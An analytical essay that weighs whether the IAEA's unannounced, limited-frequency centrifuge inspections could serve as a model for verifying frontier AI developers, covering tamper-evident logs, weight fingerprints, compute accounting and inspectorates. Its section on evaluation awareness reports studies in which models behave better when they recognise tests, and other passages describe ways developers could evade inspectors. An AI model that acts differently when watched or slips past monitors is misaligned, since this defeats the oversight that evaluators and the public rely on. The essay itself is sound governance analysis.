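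An interview also depends on what the employee dares to say. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals may make other employees more cautious either way.

### Who can test without warning

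No published terms for AI models give outsiders a right, like the one under LFUA, to enter a developer's premises without notice, but some evaluators can test a model without an appointment.

| Arrangement | Unannounced testing | Unannounced entry |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer account | Yes, of the public model | No |
| Testing before release | No, the developer supplies the model | No |
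| European Commission, Article 92 | No, it begins with a request | No |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Unusual in an audit | Unusual in an audit |
| White House accord | No right to it | No right to it |
| METR's August investigation | No | No, by invitation |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, on the systems it can reach | Has an office, but no published right to enter other areas |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Possibly, within the agreed scope | No published right |

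METR's staff at Anthropic presumably don't have to schedule each search in advance. But they work on company computers, so Anthropic can probably see what they open. A developer that can watch an evaluator's searches may learn what the evaluator suspects before the investigation is finished.

A customer account allows more surprise than anything else on the list. An evaluator can open one under an ordinary name and test the public model on any day, as often as he can afford, unless the developer recognises him or its terms of use forbid it. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that outsiders find it hard to tell when a developer has changed the model behind the interface. A larger difficulty is that the account gives access only to what the company sells. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that drove the July attack as an internal research prototype that the company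 never meant to release, so no customer could have tested it.

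## Does the centrifuge bargain suit AI models?

Centrifuge operators once objected to inspection much as AI developers do now, saying that anyone who got close enough to check the machines could also learn how to copy them. They still accepted a few unannounced visits a year with narrow measurements, and no leak through an inspector has become public since. Advocates of a similar deal for AI can fairly ask why software companies should find it harder to accept than the owners of machines that can make bomb material.

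Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a study he did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, collected much of the evidence for this argument. He cited a 1998 IAEA history that found no substantiated case since 1970 of the agency disclosing confidential safeguards information. He also showed that bitter rivals had accepted capped inspections, since American and Soviet (later Russian) missile treaties set yearly quotas of 10 to 28 visits. Under one of them, New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

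Baker's conclusion, which he called "qualified optimism", was narrower than the argument because it concerned treaties on training that uses very large numbers of chips, with checks built into the chips. He also thought success depended on preparing secure, affordable ways to inspect the hardware without exposing secrets, and a modest first system that states could later strengthen.

LFUA worked because of particular facts about centrifuge plants, so it suits AI only as far as these six premises hold there too:

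1. The activity happens in a bounded place.
2. A violation lasts longer than the delay before inspectors get in.
3. A narrow measurement can reveal it.
4. Inspectors can learn what they need without seeing what the owner hides.
5. Continuous accounting covers everything outside the secret area.
6. An independent inspectorate applies one rule to all rivals.

### What earlier comparisons concluded

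*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works comparing nuclear and AI governance. Many discussed an "IAEA for AI", but most also stressed its limits. In 2024, for example, Akash Wasil pointed to the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement. In another work that year, he and his colleagues were among those who preferred combining features of several institutions to copying one. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even when a nuclear policy would fail for AI, because we learn from finding out why. That is true, but the same argument would justify comparing AI with almost anything.

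Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think comparing AI to nuclear technology does harm. They argue that AI has far more uses, needs no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and gains strategic value gradually, whereas even one crude bomb changes a country's position. They would rather build on existing standards bodies, such as those for aviation and medicines. They mainly object to trying to keep a technology from spreading. LFUA had a more modest purpose, since Urenco already had centrifuges and inspectors only checked how it used them. Their objections therefore don't rule out a similar bargain for AI, but two of them cast doubt on particular premises behind it.

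At the other extreme, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's layers of monitoring a "vital role model" that makes violations detectable in practice. But Baker reports that safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities in states that had not accepted the Additional Protocol, including Iraq, Libya and Syria.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time rather than judging the analogy as a whole. She rated a shared database of public information highly feasible, and inventories of data-centre hardware much less feasible because they need a central body with the power to demand them. Assessing tools separately is more informative, since a plan for AI could use some tools and not others.

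### A place with walls

An AI model is a file, so unlike a centrifuge it can be sent over the internet and run in any data centre that has enough suitable chips. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies how quickly AI can spread as the key difference from nuclear technology. Inspectors could monitor one building perfectly while a copy of the model they were worried about ran in another.

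The best reply is that training a leading model, or serving it to millions of people, still takes a large and conspicuous building. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that this makes computing power easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and notes that the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. A developer could also create boundaries around its models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites for running models, with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, and says companies could build them with proven technology. A developer that kept its best model at such a site would have something quite like a cascade hall.

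A copy of a model running on a few chips is much harder to find than a large training run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and secretly runs a copy on 16 of them. Inspectors who examined 500 chips at random would have only about an 8% chance of picking one of the 16. If the developer were instead hiding a training run on 20,000 chips, inspectors would have a 99% chance of picking one of those chips by examining just 20 at random.

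*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It acknowledges that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. LFUA has a similar limit, since it can't reveal a secret plant. But building such a plant takes a government years and many centrifuges, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on a few racks of computers.

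### Two hours' notice

Under LFUA, the operator has about two hours between notification and entry. That is probably too short to reverse a change to the pipework and clean up the traces, but it is a very long time for software. An engineer can change a setting in seconds, delete an unprotected log almost as fast, and switch customers to another model in minutes. Even the weights can be moved quickly, since a one-terabyte file takes 80 seconds to copy at 100 gigabits a second.

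Unannounced visits can be useful because developers can't undo some violations before inspectors arrive. Training a leading model takes months. A company can't install a missing security system in two hours, and several hundred employees would still know that a rule had never been enforced.

Tamper-evident records could help with the faster changes. One common design works like this:

1. Whenever something relevant happens, such as an engineer loading a new model, the system writes an entry in a log.
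2. It calculates a fingerprint (a short string of characters that changes if the data changes) from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together.
3. Every hour it sends the latest fingerprint to the inspectorate, which can't read the entries from it.
4. On a visit, inspectors recalculate the fingerprints from the log and compare them with the ones they hold.

If anyone alters or deletes a log entry after an hourly fingerprint has covered it, the fingerprints no longer match. The log can therefore preserve evidence of a brief violation long after it ends, as HEU particles on a ledge do at an enrichment plant. Twelve random visits a year would have about a 0.3% chance of coinciding with a two-hour violation, even if inspectors got in immediately. If the log kept the evidence for three months and inspectors checked the right entries, the chance of detecting the violation would be 97%.

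The fingerprints protect only the entries somebody made, so if a developer's system never records a change, the log will still pass every test. A more reliable record would come from equipment the developer doesn't control. Baker suggested chips that keep a tamper-evident log of their own activity. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposed combining proof of which components are installed with tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered, all open to outside checks. Neither is ready to rely on against a determined state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that people will be able to bypass chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

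### What could play the part of enrichment

A centrifuge inspector checks whether the gas is below 20% uranium-235. This is useful because enrichment is a physical quantity with a known connection to bombs. An inspector of AI models might instead check a fingerprint of the weights, the computing power used in training, or the score on a test.

The fingerprint comes closest to a go/no-go measurement because it can show whether two files are identical without revealing anything about their contents. But an ordinary fingerprint changes completely if a single weight changes, so a developer that compressed its model to run it more cheaply would fail the check without doing anything wrong. The parties would have to register every permitted version, along with the instructions and filters around the model, since these also affect its behaviour.

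Inspectors also need to know that customers' answers come from the registered model. They could take a random sample of recorded answers and rerun the questions on that model. If another model had produced 1% of the answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of its answers 95% of the time. Recognising such an answer would be harder, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list this variation as a problem a verification system has to control. The sample would also contain customers' conversations, so the comparison should run where inspectors can't read them.

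Computing power is a physical quantity that inspectors can estimate from outside. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of capacity for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule could require outside tests for any model trained with more than a set number of operations. But Horowitz and Kahn point out that better algorithms can improve a model's performance without more computing power, so a limit low enough to cover dangerous models this year may be too high next year. The 20% limit for uranium doesn't go out of date in this way.

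Ordinary reactor fuel is also far below the enrichment limit, but no such gap separates ordinary AI models from dangerous ones. If AI's strategic value rises gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, the choice of limit will matter a great deal, and companies will build models just below it.

A test score comes closest to what people want to know, but it is the least like a physical measurement. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that an arms inspector can often ask whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Even a good test may mislead, because a model can react to being tested.

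### When the model recognises the test

An inspector's presence doesn't change the enrichment level of the gas in a pipe, but a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research and OpenAI faced this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it was aware of a test and more if it wasn't. They therefore couldn't rule out that the rate fell partly because the model got better at spotting tests.

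Anthropic found something similar later that month in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some tests. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, said models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

Suppose, for example, that a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 2% of all other situations. The evaluator will measure a failure rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the rate in ordinary use. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this error and would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number.

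Surprise visits don't solve this problem. They work against people who need time to prepare, but a model responds to what is in the test, which is the same whether or not the visit is announced. Surprise does help against a dishonest developer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that a company might identify outside testers from their questions or internet addresses and give them doctored answers, so testers should vary both.

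Evaluators can make tests more realistic, study records of real use, or look for signs of test awareness inside the model. Records of real use seem the most promising for common failures, but they won't reveal a dangerous skill that no customer has yet asked for. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), methods for interpreting a model's internals can't yet provide evidence that experts would universally accept. All three remedies require deeper access than a go/no-go measurement was meant to allow.

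### Secrets that inspectors can do without

The HSP could succeed only because inspectors needed to see the pipes between the centrifuges, not inside the centrifuges themselves. Parts of an AI developer's work can be divided the same way. An inspector can learn which file is running without reading it, and whether a door was locked without knowing what was behind it. But an inspector may also want to know why a model behaves as it does. The answer may lie in its training, where no cover or fixed route can separate the evidence from the trade secret.

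Choussat and Khoja (2026) reply in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that these secrets are already poorly protected. Employees change companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message systems, and a foreign state could bribe an insider or break in. Letting inspectors see everything would therefore add less risk than it seems.

They are probably right that a major state could steal a good deal, but a company could still lose something by handing its secrets over. A theft may fail or get only part of the material, and smaller rivals usually can't mount one at all. Urenco, for example, still had reason to protect its designs after Khan left with them, because many other countries didn't have them.

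### Books that balance

LFUA can work with only a few visits to the cascade hall because inspectors check most of a plant's uranium outside it. Their accounts can reveal a theft because stolen uranium is missing from the plant. But a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, so an inventory of files would still balance.

Chips can't be copied, and this is the basis of what Baker, Kulp and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors would add up the chips a developer has and check that declared work accounts for their time:

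chip-hours available = training + serving customers + internal use + idle time

A developer with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If the accounts were accurate to within 2%, the uncertainty would be about 17.5 million chip-hours, enough to run 2,000 chips all year or 8,000 for three months. That could hide a substantial project, and accounting for material at large centrifuge plants has the same problem.

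Categories of use are harder to verify than total use. A chip that is supposedly serving customers could be training a new model, and both tasks use electricity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure power. Secure computers would then compare the results with what the developer declared. Naci Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that monitoring traffic between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost. Traffic inside the building is much heavier, so monitoring it would probably have to be introduced gradually.

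Accounting also has to cover undeclared data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes a promise taken from the missile treaties that neither side will interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation. Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that inspectors can find. This is sensible, but Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China, so the starting figures would be incomplete.

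The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. Until states install it, surprise visits to an AI developer would have to serve some of the purposes that the cylinder checks serve at a centrifuge plant.

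### One inspectorate and one rule

Like the HSP governments, AI developers worry about accepting a burden that their competitors escape. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among leading figures that development might have to slow down, and a belief that no company could risk slowing down alone. Admitting inspectors is a much smaller burden than slowing down, but a company that was alone in admitting them would still take a risk that its rivals avoided.

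Each developer now chooses its own evaluators and negotiates terms with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also proposes a separate body to oversee the auditors. A government could impose both on the companies in its territory. That would be enough for a national version of the bargain, and a cautious company wouldn't have to compete at home against one that refused to be audited.

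Rivals in other countries would still be outside it. Hatz recounts how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The HSP had an easier task, because all six governments already had centrifuges and wanted to keep them from others. The United States and China have less in common, and whichever was ahead in AI would risk exposing more secrets.

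An international inspectorate would also struggle to hire people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hoped to join one of those companies soon would not be fully independent of it.

The best reply is that inspectorates take time to gain acceptance. Baker quotes an IAEA history, according to which states would once have seen unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. But several grew because something had gone badly wrong, as in Iraq, and waiting for an AI disaster would be a poor way to get stronger inspections.

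### Three checks

The table applies the six premises to three things an outsider might want to verify.

| Premise | The deployed model is the one evaluated | Promised security and internal limits are in force | The model lacks a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded place | Mostly, at large scale | Mostly | Only for copies the developer controls |
| Violation outlasts the delay | With tamper-evident records | Yes for buildings and habits; settings need records | Yes |
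| Narrow measurement | Yes, a fingerprint | For some limits | No |
| Separable secrets | Yes | Partly | Seldom |
| Accounting elsewhere | Not yet | Not yet | Of little help |
| One inspectorate and rule | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| **Fit** | **Good** | **Partial** | **Poor** |

The bargain best suits checking that the deployed model is the one that was evaluated. The evaluator registers the model's fingerprint after testing it. On a day the developer can't predict, inspectors choose 50 of the machines that serve customers and ask each for signed proof of the model it is running. They learn only whether the models match the fingerprint. If 5% of the machines were running something else, the sample would include at least one of them 92% of the time.

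Most of this could happen remotely, which would change the purpose of visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using them only to check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Newer proposals for centrifuge plants use visits in much the same way. The approach needs hardware that can produce trustworthy proof, and it does not address models that a company uses only internally.

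Promises about security and internal use are a more mixed case. If a developer has promised that no employee acting alone can copy the weights, inspectors who arrive without warning can ask an employee to try it with a dummy file. Surprise is valuable because, with a week's notice, the company could arrange a flawless demonstration.

Suppose an AI company has promised that its agents never work unattended for more than eight hours. A program could search the job records and show inspectors only the number of runs that exceeded the limit. But staff could divide a 40-hour task into five eight-hour runs, and inspectors would notice only if they knew what the runs were for. To find out, they would have to read about research the company wants to keep secret. Centrifuge inspectors also need context for their readings, but research notes are much more useful to a competitor than the position of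 a valve. Some limits avoid this problem. If the company promises that no AI agent can start a training run, inspectors can check the system's permissions without learning what anyone is training.

The bargain is poorly suited to finding dangerous capabilities, even though a capability doesn't disappear in two hours. Testers need time to find out what a model can do, because they learn by following up odd results, and a failed attempt may mean only that they asked in the wrong way. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and the most informative evidence is often secret. A few short visits with a go/no-go instrument would produce a clean record whether or not the model was dangerous.

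Surprise could still help if outsiders chose at random which saved version of a model to test, because the developer could not then prepare one specially for them. The outsiders would still need weeks to test it.

### Occasional visits or permanent access

Choussat and Khoja reject restricting inspectors to a narrow view. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read messages, code, work logs and records of computing use, question staff, and check physical equipment. Choussat and Khoja believe such inspections could verify detailed limits on AI research without any new technology.

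*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same trade more cautiously. It says that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. This deals well with the problem of unfinished hardware, but it requires much more trust in the inspectors. It also reverses the approach of the centrifuge states, which used instruments so that inspectors could see less.

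The United States and the Soviet Union have tried permanent presence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But they watched from outside the gate, whereas whole-lab inspectors would read the engineers' messages. Baker adds that New START later dropped this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

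Based on data from 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a middle course, with continuous monitoring of computing as the main layer and on-site inspections as a backstop. Anomalies would trigger some inspections, and others would be routine. The routine ones matter because a developer that knew inspectors came only after an alarm could concentrate on not setting one off. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, the IAEA sets the frequency of its regular inspections by the type of plant and the amount of material in it, rather than waiting for something suspicious.

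The pace of AI development is also a reason not to rely on a few visits. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Four visits a year would leave most versions unexamined.

A cap on visits makes sense at a centrifuge plant because inspectors may learn a little more each time they enter. Repeated fingerprint checks on a model reveal no more about its weights than a single check, so a developer has little reason to limit their number. Visits to check security and internal limits expose people and research, so capping them would be a reasonable concession. A cap on tests for dangerous capabilities would mostly limit how much evaluators could find.
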